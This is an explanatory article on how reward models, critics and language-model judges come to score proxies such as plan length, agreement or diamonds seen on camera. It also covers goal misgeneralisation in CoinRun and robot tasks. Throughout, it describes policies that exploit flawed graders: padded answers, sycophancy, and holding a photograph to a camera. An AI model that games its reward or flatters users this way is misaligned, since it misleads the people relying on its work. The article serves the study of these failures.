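# Learned graders of plans: how they come to score something other than what was intended, and how to check them

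## What is a learned grader, and in what sense can it drift?

A learned grader is a model trained to score the proposals of another model, or of another part of the same system. Developers use one when nobody can write a formula for what they want. A short program can check whether a sum is right, but not whether an answer is helpful or a research proposal is worth a year of work. So developers collect examples of human judgement, train a model to reproduce them, and use that model to grade many thousands of proposals. The model may learn something other than the judgement they intended, and the difference may grow.

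In the basic set-up, an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. A plan is any course of action that the grader can score before anyone carries it out, such as a sequence of moves in a game or a written proposal. Suppose a company asks an AI for plans to produce diamonds. The actor writes one plan to rent a high-pressure press and grow stones from seed crystals, another to reopen a flooded mine, and a third to buy cut glass and relabel it as diamond. The grader scores them 8.1, 5.5 and 2.0.

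What the company wants plans scored on, the intended criterion, is the number of real diamonds that would exist afterwards. The grader cannot count those, since nothing has happened yet. It has only the text of the plan, and its score depends on whichever features of the text training has tied to good marks. That dependence is its learned criterion. If the sound plans in the training data usually had a table of monthly output, a table may raise the score all by itself. Such a feature is a proxy: it goes together with diamonds in the training data and can come apart from them elsewhere. (Diamonds make a good test case because nobody disputes what a diamond is. Whatever goes wrong, the vagueness of human values is not to blame.)

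### Reward models, critics and language-model judges

Reward models came into wide use through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure used to train ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the output receives a numerical score, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) break RLHF into three steps in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: people give feedback on a model's outputs, developers fit a reward model to that feedback, and reinforcement learning adjusts the original model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

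A request and one complete response go into the reward model, and a single number comes out. The usual training data are pairs of responses to the same request, with a person's mark against the better one. Nobody supplies any numbers, so the scores have to come from an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

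Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes training as minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs, which makes the recorded human choices as probable as possible. If the model scores the press one point above the mine, the penalty is 0.31 if the human also chose the press and 1.31 if the human chose the mine.

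The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. The press plan's 8.1 therefore means only that it beats the other plans for the same request, not that it is good. Training does not tie any score to a quantity of diamonds.

A critic, also called a value function, grades a situation partway through a task, such as when the press is running, two batches are finished and there is money for one more. It predicts the reward still to come, V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s], where s is the situation, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards from this moment onwards, and γ is a discount on later rewards (language-model work usually sets it to 1, meaning no discount). Developers train the critic by regression. They run the policy, meaning the model they are training, add up the reward that followed each moment, and adjust the critic to move its prediction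 towards that sum.

The diamond company's critic therefore predicts whatever reward the policy receives. If a reward model supplies that reward, the critic forecasts the model's scores rather than anything about the diamonds. Its forecast also holds for only one policy. A half-finished batch is worth more when a more skilled policy will finish it, so the correct forecast changes as the policy learns. Lambert contrasts this with outcome reward models, which learn from fixed labels of right and wrong answers.

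A language-model judge is a general language model that developers prompt, and sometimes train further, to grade outputs. It takes the request, the response and often a rubric, a written list of criteria, and produces a score for each item and a total. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the total as a weighted sum, r = Σ wₖsₖ, where sₖ is the score on item k and wₖ is its weight. A rubric for a diamond-making plan might include items such as "names a source of carbon" and "the budget covers the electricity". Much of the appeal of a rubric is that anyone can read it. Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for four large production models, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4.

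A judge model that scores plans against a handwritten rubric is still a learned grader, because its interpretation of the rubric comes from training, first on a vast body of text and then on whatever its developers added. Someone who writes "the budget is realistic" has little control over what the judge will count as realistic. Readers can inspect the rubric's wording but not how the judge applies it.

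Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) built a grader for research plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They had a language model extract a research goal and a rubric from each of a set of published papers, and a second model cut each rubric down to ten items. They then trained a model to write research plans, using a frozen copy of that model from before the training as the grader. For each rubric item, the grader lists which of seven general guidelines, such as "no overlooked flaws" and "cost and effort efficient", the relevant part of the plan violates. The item counts as satisfied only if the list is empty, and the score is the fraction of items satisfied. The copy can usefully grade the plans because it is given the rubric and the model writing them is not.

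Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the research goals. But in early training runs, the plans became much longer. A longer plan can score higher without being better, because it covers more rubric items and language-model judges tend to favour length. Goel and colleagues therefore had to set a strict limit on the length of the final plan.

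### Grading during training and grading at the moment of decision

Developers can use any of these graders to supply the reward while they train a policy, or to score candidate plans at decision time. The simplest case of scoring at decision time is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N plans, the grader scores them, and the system keeps the top one without changing the model.

The harmful errors in a grader are those that differ from plan to plan. If a grader adds two points to every score, the ranking of plans does not change. Training is also unaffected under the common algorithms, because they compare each score with a baseline, such as the average for a group of responses, so the two points cancel.

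Suppose the diamond grader gives two undeserved points to any plan with a table of output figures, and one plan in ten has a table of unsupported figures. In best-of-N, the fault can only affect the choice among plans the actor would have written anyway. The chance that at least one candidate has an unsupported table is about a third with four candidates and about four in five with sixteen. Sometimes that plan wins and the company loses its money. But once the company replaces the grader, the fault doesn't affect the next decision, because it hasn't changed the actor.

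In training, the grader's error does become part of the model. Each round makes empty tables slightly more likely, so the next batch contains more of them, and the grader gives them the bonus again. Eventually nearly every plan has one, and the model keeps adding them even if the developers discard the grader. Consistent errors like this add up over thousands of updates, whereas random ones tend to average out and so do less harm. That is some reason to worry about language-model judges in particular, because by Lambert's rule of thumb human preference data are noisy with little bias, while AI feedback has little noise and a lot of bias. Lambert also notes that online reinforcement learning moves a model's output probabilities much further from their starting point than best-of-N does.

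On the other hand, training can reinforce only plans that the policy produced, and a policy shaped by high scores does not necessarily seek them. (Whether anyone should build an agent that does has been in dispute since 2022.) Developers can also combine the two uses. In rejection sampling, they pick the top-scoring responses, as in best-of-N, and then train the model on them, so an error that would have affected only one selection has a lasting effect on the model.

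### Three things that go by the name of drift

A grader can have the wrong criterion from the day its training ends. Casper and colleagues class this as a fundamental limitation of RLHF: many different scoring functions fit the same set of human comparisons, so a reward model can settle on a poor proxy even when every label is correct. Nothing has moved in this case. The scores may match human opinion on every plan that anyone has checked, and the fault stays hidden until tables and diamonds part company. (When an agent itself picks up the wrong goal in this way, the name is goal misgeneralisation.)

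A grader can also drift while staying fixed, if the plans it scores change. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call this "judge drift" and define it as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended human evaluation policy as the stream of cases changes. They are writing about deployed chatbots, where the users or the application's policies may change. In reinforcement learning, training itself changes the stream, even without any outside change. The reward model tends to be inaccurate away from its training data, which Casper and colleagues observe "is precisely where the policy will learn to go".

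More data of the old kind would not fix this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the problem as covariate shift under misspecification. If a reward model cannot represent human judgement exactly, its best fit depends on which responses it was trained on. In the same way, a straight line fitted to the left half of a curve fits the right half badly, however many points one measures on the left. Fixed rubrics have a related weakness. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes how they saturate as the policy improves. Most responses come to satisfy most items, so the scores stop separating good responses from better ones, and superficial shortcuts become an easy way to earn the remaining points.

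Finally, the grader's own parameters can change during training. This is normal for a critic and is becoming common for rubric-based graders. In *ARCO* (2026), the model that writes the rubrics and step scores learns from the same attempts at the task as the policy it grades, so each keeps changing what the other learns from. *EvoLM* (2026) trains a rubric generator alongside the policy but keeps the judge's parameters fixed. Casper and colleagues warn that gathering fresh feedback from the policy's own outputs can make overrated features steadily more common in the data while underrated ones disappear, leaving little data to correct the error.

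But a grader can also change for the better. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), where graders and agents evolve together, one of the automated reviewers of scientific papers accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. The system collected the AI-written papers that the outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates and was still 80% accurate.

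All three situations can be described by one quantity, the gap, which is the grader's score minus the intended criterion, with both on the same scale, averaged over the plans the policy is producing now. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so for them one would instead count how often the grader and the intended criterion rank two plans differently. In the diamond example, one plan in ten has an empty table and gets two undeserved points for it, so the gap is 0.2. If training raises the share to nine in ten, the gap grows to 1.8 even though the grader has not changed.

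All three situations matter in what follows, but "drift" will mean only that the gap grows during training, whatever the cause. A grader that was wrong from the start, or one whose parameters have changed, has drifted only if its gap has widened during training.

Developers can separate the causes if they keep old copies of the system and the evaluator. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends rescoring saved states of the system with different versions of the evaluator, which isolates changes in the evaluator, and comparing successive states under one fixed reference, which isolates changes in the system. This distinction can easily be lost in a single number. Shan and Shao propose to measure drift as one minus the correlation between a grader's present scores and its original scores on a frozen set of responses. This measure stays at zero for a grader with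 fixed parameters, even if the grader badly misjudges new plans, and it would rise for a grader that has improved, like the paper reviewer.

The gap between a grader's reward and the truth does not always grow as a policy learns. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a training run on questions with known answers, where the reward could be checked against the truth for all 25,600 responses that the policy produced. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. This was a short run with a small model on tasks that have an answer key, so it is only weak evidence about research plans.

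The human ratings used to check a grader can also drift. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves, and the rating of one human-written idea rose by 0.44 points even though the idea was unchanged. New AI-generated ideas had seemed to improve on the earlier batch by 0.29 points, but no lasting gain remained after correcting for the raters' drift. A grader of research proposals is exposed to this problem, unlike a diamond count, because its developers can compare it only with people's opinions.

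## Why would training give a grader a different criterion from the intended one?

Training adjusts a grader until its scores match a set of labels, and the intended criterion influences the result only through those labels. The diamond company wants real diamonds, but the training algorithm receives only plans and the labels someone gave them. Any criterion that reproduces the labels counts as a success, including one that nobody intended.

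### Many criteria fit the same labels

Even a grader with only two weights can go wrong in this way. Suppose a linear grader multiplies each feature of a plan by a weight and adds the results. The first feature is 1 if the plan yields real diamonds and 0 if it does not. The second is 3 if diamonds are visible on the company's camera and 0 if they are not; the larger value represents a feature that registers more strongly in the grader's input. In the training data, real and visible diamonds always occur together, so every plan has the features (1, 3) or (0, 0).

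Suppose the label for every plan that works is a score of s. Any weights that satisfy w₁ + 3w₂ = s will produce that score. The company wants w₁ = s and w₂ = 0, which score the diamonds and ignore the camera. But the weights w₁ = 0 and w₂ = s/3, which score only the camera, fit every label equally well.

Ordinary training picks neither. If both weights start at zero, every update adds some multiple of (1, 3), because no other non-zero input ever reaches the grader. The weights therefore stay in the ratio 1 to 3, and training stops at

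w₁ = s/10, w₂ = 3s/10

Of all the weights that fit, these also have the smallest sum of squares, so the usual penalty on large weights favours them too. A plan that works scores s/10 + 9s/10 = s, but a plan that holds a photograph of diamonds up to the camera scores 0.9s, and a plan that grows real diamonds in an unlit vault scores only 0.1s. In general, two features that always occur together contribute to the score in proportion to the squares of their values, so a feature three times as strong contributes nine times as much.

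A million more plans of the same kind would leave the weights where they are, because each one repeats the equation w₁ + 3w₂ = s. A single photograph plan with a label of 0 would correct them, since it requires 3w₂ = 0 and so leaves w₁ = s. Somebody has to think of the photograph first, though. That is easy with two features and much harder with a reward model built on a large language model, which represents a huge number of features that nobody has listed. (An agent can make the same mistake about its own goal, as agents trained on the video game CoinRun did.)

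### Labels carry the habits of the people who write them

Every label in the photograph example was right. In practice, labels come from people in a hurry or from language models, and some are wrong.

The effect of rater errors depends on whether they are random. If raters choose the worse of two plans in a random 10% of pairs, the better plan still wins nine comparisons in ten and ends up with the higher score. But if raters treat every long plan as one point better than it is, the Bradley-Terry fit includes that extra point in its scores. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of the extra point more precise but doesn't remove it.

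Asking people for comparisons can itself introduce an error. Casper and colleagues give the example of an action A that evaluators always recognise as worth 1, and an action B that they recognise as worth 10 in 40% of cases and mistakenly rate as 0 in the rest. B's average rating is still 4, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. People also disagree with one another, with agreement rates of 63% to 77% in the studies that Casper and colleagues collect. A single reward model treats this disagreement as noise, so it learns the majority's preference as its criterion.

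The best-known taste of this kind is for agreement, and it is thought to make language models sycophantic, meaning that they tend to tell users what they want to hear. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the usual explanation: raters favour responses that match their own views, the reward model learns this preference, and reinforcement learning amplifies it. The labels support only a weak version of this explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of human comparisons. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers hired by Anthropic, Chatbot Arena from visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. A language-model judge rated how far each response sided with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table gives the share of comparisons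 in which people chose the more agreeable response minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three collections, and much of the preference for agreement occurs where the user was right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people judging answers to their own questions often favored answers supporting moral claims that deserved a challenge. So the bias depends heavily on who the raters are and what the developers ask them to do.

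The other two collections may still be unsafe to learn from. If agreement usually accompanies correctness, the labels rarely separate the two, as with the diamonds and the camera, and a grader may learn to reward agreement itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they trained no models on the human labels, so their audit doesn't show how much of the preference a reward model would learn.

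Labels from language models also reflect the models' preferences, and written instructions do not reliably remove them. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the reward model is a weighted list of readable rubric items, which makes its criterion easy to inspect. One version learned its weights from choices that Google's Gemma model made using Anthropic's constitution for Claude as a guide. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive.

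Someone who asks for a supportive assistant may get a grader that marks down corrections, because the grader's instructions can themselves reward the wrong thing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a judge applying either a rubric for one of 20 values or a rubric for its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained for the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test questions, against 36.9% for the models trained for the opposites, and the rate was higher for every value than for its opposite. The effect was small, and the researchers had picked those values because judges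 applying them tended to favour sycophantic answers. When they chose 20 values at random, training for the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others, compared with training for the opposite.

Finished reward models show the same sorts of bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top model on a public ranking. On school maths problems, it compared a wrong answer with a correct answer of ordinary length and with a padded version of the correct answer, nearly three times as long. An older model did no better than chance when both answers were of ordinary length, but it often picked the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and were more likely to score a wrong answer above a correct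 one if the correct one was padded. All five models also preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant wrong one. When a correct answer began with an admission of doubt, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

The overcorrection suggests that the data caused the length bias, since changing the data reversed it. It also suggests that a developer can't simply remove the preference for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that part of the link between length and reward reflects content, because a longer answer often contains more information. It also reports that a policy trained to exploit a reward model's bias toward either length or agreement becomes worse on the other as well.

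Careful raters would avoid many of these errors, though not the ones that nobody can see from the material in front of them.

### Correct labels can still lead to the wrong feature

Causal confusion means relying on a feature that accompanies the cause of the labels instead of on the cause itself. The camera is an extreme case because nothing in the data separates it from the diamonds. Usually the data contain some evidence that separates the two, but training can still give weight to the wrong feature.

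The early systematic work used simulated robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) took three tasks with a known reward function and used that function to label 52,326 pairs of robot movements, so the labels contained no human mistakes. They fitted a reward model to the labels, then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

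| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The robots learned to do what the reward model scored highly, so their training was not to blame. In the feeding task, the model gave the bad policy 277 points and the good one 124, although their true rewards were −27 and 129.

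In the feeding task, the learned reward relied on the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of the distance between them. Nearly all the training movements approached the patient's mouth from the front, where the two shrink together. But the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the learned reward kept rising as the robot carried the food behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was very weakly correlated with high reward in the training data. The robot folded its arm and spun much faster than anything in that data, which multiplied a tiny error into a large score.

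Tien and colleagues also varied the conditions one at a time. Removing the irrelevant features from the reward model's input greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help with feeding, because the misleading feature, the spoon's position, was one the model needed. Adding noise to the labels made the policies much worse, even where accuracy on new pairs stayed as high as before. Hiding the food on the spoon from the feeding reward model cut the robot's success from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food either, which suggests that a grader may need information that the actor can do without.

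In 2023, Casper and colleagues treated this work as evidence of a fundamental limit on RLHF. Robots with a few dozen sensor readings are very different from language models, but later results with text support the same conclusion. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), the training data linked the phrase "Yes, you are right" to correct answers. In the worst test condition, where that link had changed, an ordinary small reward model was right 47% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that assigned random scores.

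Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, explain why this happens in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. For a model that is linear in its features, DPO amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the preferred and the rejected response. A linear Bradley-Terry reward model has a loss of the same form, so the same reasoning applies to it.

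Let q be the preferred response's lead over the rejected one in real quality, and p its lead in some proxy such as length. With one feature of each kind, and as long as the model's scores stay fairly close together, their solution gives the proxy a weight proportional to

E[q²]·E[p] − E[qp]·E[q]

where E is the average over all the pairs. The weight can differ from zero for two reasons. Preferred responses may have more of the proxy on average, which makes E[p] positive. Or the proxy may rise and fall with quality, which makes E[qp] positive, and then some of the weight meant for quality leaks across. The two terms cancel only if preferred responses lead in the proxy by exactly as much as its link with quality predicts. Otherwise the proxy keeps a weight, however many pairs there are and even if every label is correct.

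Because of this exception, correlation alone is not enough to make a grader learn the wrong criterion. The proxy must also predict the labels slightly better or worse than a straight-line relationship with quality would. Real data will rarely match that relationship exactly.

Moya and colleagues also tested a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, by training it to choose between two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined the right answer, but in the training data, irrelevant details such as street number and lobby size correlated almost perfectly with it. The model chose correctly 92% of the time while this correlation held, 74% when they removed it and 64% when they reversed it. So the model had learned a good deal about the relevant attributes, but it also relied on the irrelevant ones.

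### A grader inherits preferences from its base model

Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model further on comparisons, so its weights do not start at zero. The two-feature grader gives an idea of the consequences.

Suppose that grader starts with the weights (0.3s, −0.1s). A working plan then scores 0.3s − 0.3s = 0, as it would with zero weights, so training adds the same (s/10, 3s/10) as before. The final weights are (0.4s, 0.2s), and the photograph scores 0.6s. If the grader starts with (−0.3s, 0.1s) instead, it ends with (−0.2s, 0.4s). The photograph then scores 1.2s, more than a working plan, and the real diamonds in the vault score −0.2s. Both graders give every plan in the training data the same score.

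Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined whether anything like this happens in real reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They started from a method called exhaustive token search. Researchers give the reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", have it score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer, and rank the results. The results therefore don't depend on which answers a researcher thought of trying. An earlier study that used the method had found that a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

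To see whether this held more widely, Christian and colleagues compared ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. They had each model score lists of words from psychology instead of its whole vocabulary. The lists covered two categories into which psychologists sort many human concerns: agency, or individual achievement ("success", "ability"), and communion, or relationships ("love", "friends"). The researchers asked the question in 54 wordings, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

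When ranking words for the best thing, the Llama models placed agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed for the worst thing. The effect was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations) and relative, since both families scored communion words highly. The ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama models.

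These ten models also differed in their training data and methods, so the comparison could not by itself establish the cause. Christian and colleagues therefore examined the language models that the reward models were built on. Before any reward-model training, both the original and the instruction-trained versions of Gemma and Llama had the same split in the probabilities they gave to agency and communion words.

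The researchers could also express the difference between two language models as a reward. If reinforcement learning had turned model 1 into model 2, the reward responsible would have been, apart from a constant for each question,

r(x, y) = β log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x))

where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to answer y to question x, and β is a positive scaling factor. This ratio can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they multiplied its logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure recovered all ten. They then applied it to the step from a small Gemma to a small Llama. Out of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" came top. "Love" came second from bottom, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom"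 beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma with a Llama, covering models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size.

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons, settings and Bradley-Terry loss for both. Every 1,000 steps, they saved a copy of each model and used it to score every token in its vocabulary. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models' rankings was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved copies. During training, the Gemma model raised its scores for words like "choice", and the Llama model raised its scores for words like "families". From about a third of the way through training, the rankings settled with a gap still between them.

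Christian and colleagues repeated the experiment with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second collection. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma. A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, preferred communion even more strongly than Gemma did. Its gap did not narrow at all during training on Skywork, and it was still there after 106,000 comparisons. They also examined reward models that another group had built on Gemma and Llama with more than 630,000 comparisons, and found a large gap. But that group's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and it may well preserve the base model's preferences too.

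These results cover only one-word answers to broad questions, and the retrained models were small. Nobody has shown that a Llama grader and a Gemma grader would choose different plans for making diamonds. But the controlled runs show that two developers who use identical comparisons can end up with graders that have different criteria just because they started from different base models.

### Which of these causes more data removes

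More labels of the same kind average out random labeling errors. They also weaken inherited preferences, at least for Llama and Gemma, because even comparisons about other subjects carry some information about what people value. They don't correct a bias that the raters share, or help the grader distinguish two features that always occur together.

Causal confusion is where intuition is most likely to mislead, because the data may already contain the evidence that would separate the features. More data did not help Tien and colleagues with the itch-scratching robot, and neither did a larger reward model. The robot improved drastically only when they gave the reward model an extra input that recorded whether a scratch had happened. In their experiments with noisy labels, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than others that had seen less data and reached 98.5%. Moya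 and colleagues trained a small neural network on 2,000 to 128,000 pairs and tested it on pairs where the proxy gave the wrong answer. Their accompanying post, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, reports that accuracy stayed near 25% at every training size.

Adding ties to the training data did help. Ties are pairs of equal or nearly equal quality that differ in the irrelevant features, and their winners were labelled at random. Any weight on an irrelevant feature makes the model confident about a random label. Confident mistakes raise the loss more than confident successes lower it, so training shrinks the weight. With ties as a quarter of the training set, the network's accuracy on the reversed pairs rose to about 70%. In the hotel test, accuracy rose from 64% to 87%. Developers don't need to know which irrelevant features to worry about, as long as the tied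 pairs differ in them.

The variety of models that write the responses matters for a similar reason. If one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones, any stylistic difference between the two models predicts the label. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues that such accidental signals are more likely with a few pairs of models than with a large and diverse pool. In its experiments with a single pair, the policy kept getting better at telling preferred responses from rejected ones, but its performance did not improve to match.

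Readers of the post raised an obvious weakness of ties, which is that somebody has to judge that two responses are equally good. Raters who are swayed by appearances will pick out pairs that look equally good to them. Training on those pairs can remove the grader's dependence on lobby size or length, but it can't make the grader's judgement better than the best judgement available to the people who chose the ties.

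## Is this the same failure as an agent learning the wrong values?

An agent can also learn the wrong criterion even if every reward it received in training was correct, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The grader's failure is similar because in both cases several criteria fit the training data, and training settles on one that nobody intended. But an agent acts on its criterion, whereas a grader only assigns scores. And an agent trained with a faulty grader may have learned exactly what it was rewarded for.

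### What counts as goal misgeneralisation

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent trained on a reward R and then placed in an environment that differs from its training. Its goal has misgeneralised if it still acts capably there but earns little R, apparently because it is pursuing some other reward, R′. If the agent instead gets stuck in a corner, they call that a failure of capability.

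To make "appears to pursue" precise, the researchers compared two explanations of the agent's path. The first is that the agent is heading for a goal, and the second is that it is following a fixed set of reactions. They averaged the path's probability over many possible goals for the first explanation, and over many possible sets of reactions for the second. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if the path is more probable under the first. They tried this on artificial paths through a small grid. A path that led to where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, and a path that mostly wandered had 7%. The definition also requires low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the researchers never formally defined "low".

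Goal misgeneralisation has two preconditions. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in a new setting, because otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of moves. Second, a proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but diverge from it later. These conditions are not sufficient, because whether the agent learns the proxy also depends on the network and the training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the real objective or provide more frequent feedback.

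*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to any learning system. It adds the condition that the model must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little further tuning would get the model to do it well. It does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

On this broader definition, a grader can misgeneralise by itself. The two-feature grader, which learned to score diamonds mainly by their appearance on camera, is an example. It also meets the capability condition, since one photograph plan labelled 0 would correct it.

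| Element | Agent that makes diamonds | Grader that scores plans for making them |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Produce diamonds | Score plans by the diamonds they would produce |
| Proxy | Diamonds visible on camera | Diamonds visible on camera |
| New situation | A photograph of diamonds is within reach | Someone proposes a plan that uses a photograph |
| Competent pursuit | The agent holds the photograph up to the camera | The grader reliably gives such plans high scores |

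The match is loosest in the last row, because a grader doesn't pursue goals. It can only keep detecting its proxy accurately in unfamiliar plans, and the actor has to supply the skill to carry out a high-scoring plan, such as putting a photograph in front of a camera. A grader whose scores became noise on unfamiliar plans would be the counterpart of an agent stuck in a corner. It would be useless, but it wouldn't push the actor steadily in one direction.

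The new situation also tends to arise differently. An agent usually faces one because something outside it changes, while a grader faces one because the plans change, often because training has improved the actor. But an agent's own improvement can also create a new situation. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees in a small simulated world where trees grew back faster if more were left standing. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that chopping as fast as it could always earned it more reward. Once it became skilled, chopping that fast usually meant cutting down every tree, and the agent then got almost no reward for a long period before it learned to leave some.

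Both definitions assume that the agent's reward was correct, which can fail when a grader supplies the reward. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained on, while an agent that exploits a badly specified reward scores well. If the camera grader trains a policy that ends up holding photographs to the camera, the policy scores well, so its problem is a bad reward. The misgeneralisation happened one step earlier, when the grader learned from the company's labels. The simulated robot that carried food behind a patient's head also had a bad reward, since its learned reward was high and its true reward was low.

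Real systems can be hard to classify this way. Shah and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model, explained how to commit crimes because it had learned to be informative even when that was harmful. But OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a reward model, which may itself have favoured informative answers to harmful questions. Alternatively, the rewards may have been sound and the policy may have generalised badly from them. We can't tell which happened from the answers alone.

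### CoinRun, where an actor and its critic both went wrong

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place.

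The agent avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Every reward had been correct, since the agent only ever received points for coins. In the training levels, though, going right earned just as much as going for the coin.

The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. They also calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than this, so it wasn't completely indifferent to coins.

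The experiment is relevant to graders because the agent included one, a critic trained alongside the actor that chose the moves. Training makes a move more likely when it turns out better than the critic predicted. The actor and critic learned from the same levels and rewards and shared most of the network that processed the image.

It is easy to see why the critic might ignore the coin. The algorithm discounted later rewards by 0.1% per step. If the agent always reaches the coin, a position k steps away is worth

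V = 10 × 0.999ᵏ

or 9.90 at ten steps and 9.05 at a hundred (leaving aside a rescaling of the rewards). In the training levels, the distance to the end wall is enough to calculate this. Seeing the coin adds no information.

To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues collected its predictions for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic predicted a much higher value at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also mapped which pixels most affected the prediction. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although the maps did not rule out a small effect from the coin.

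If the actor had the same criterion as the critic, it should stay at the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right, even though the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The designers intended the agent to get the coin, but the critic scored the wall highly and the actor went right. The researchers describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

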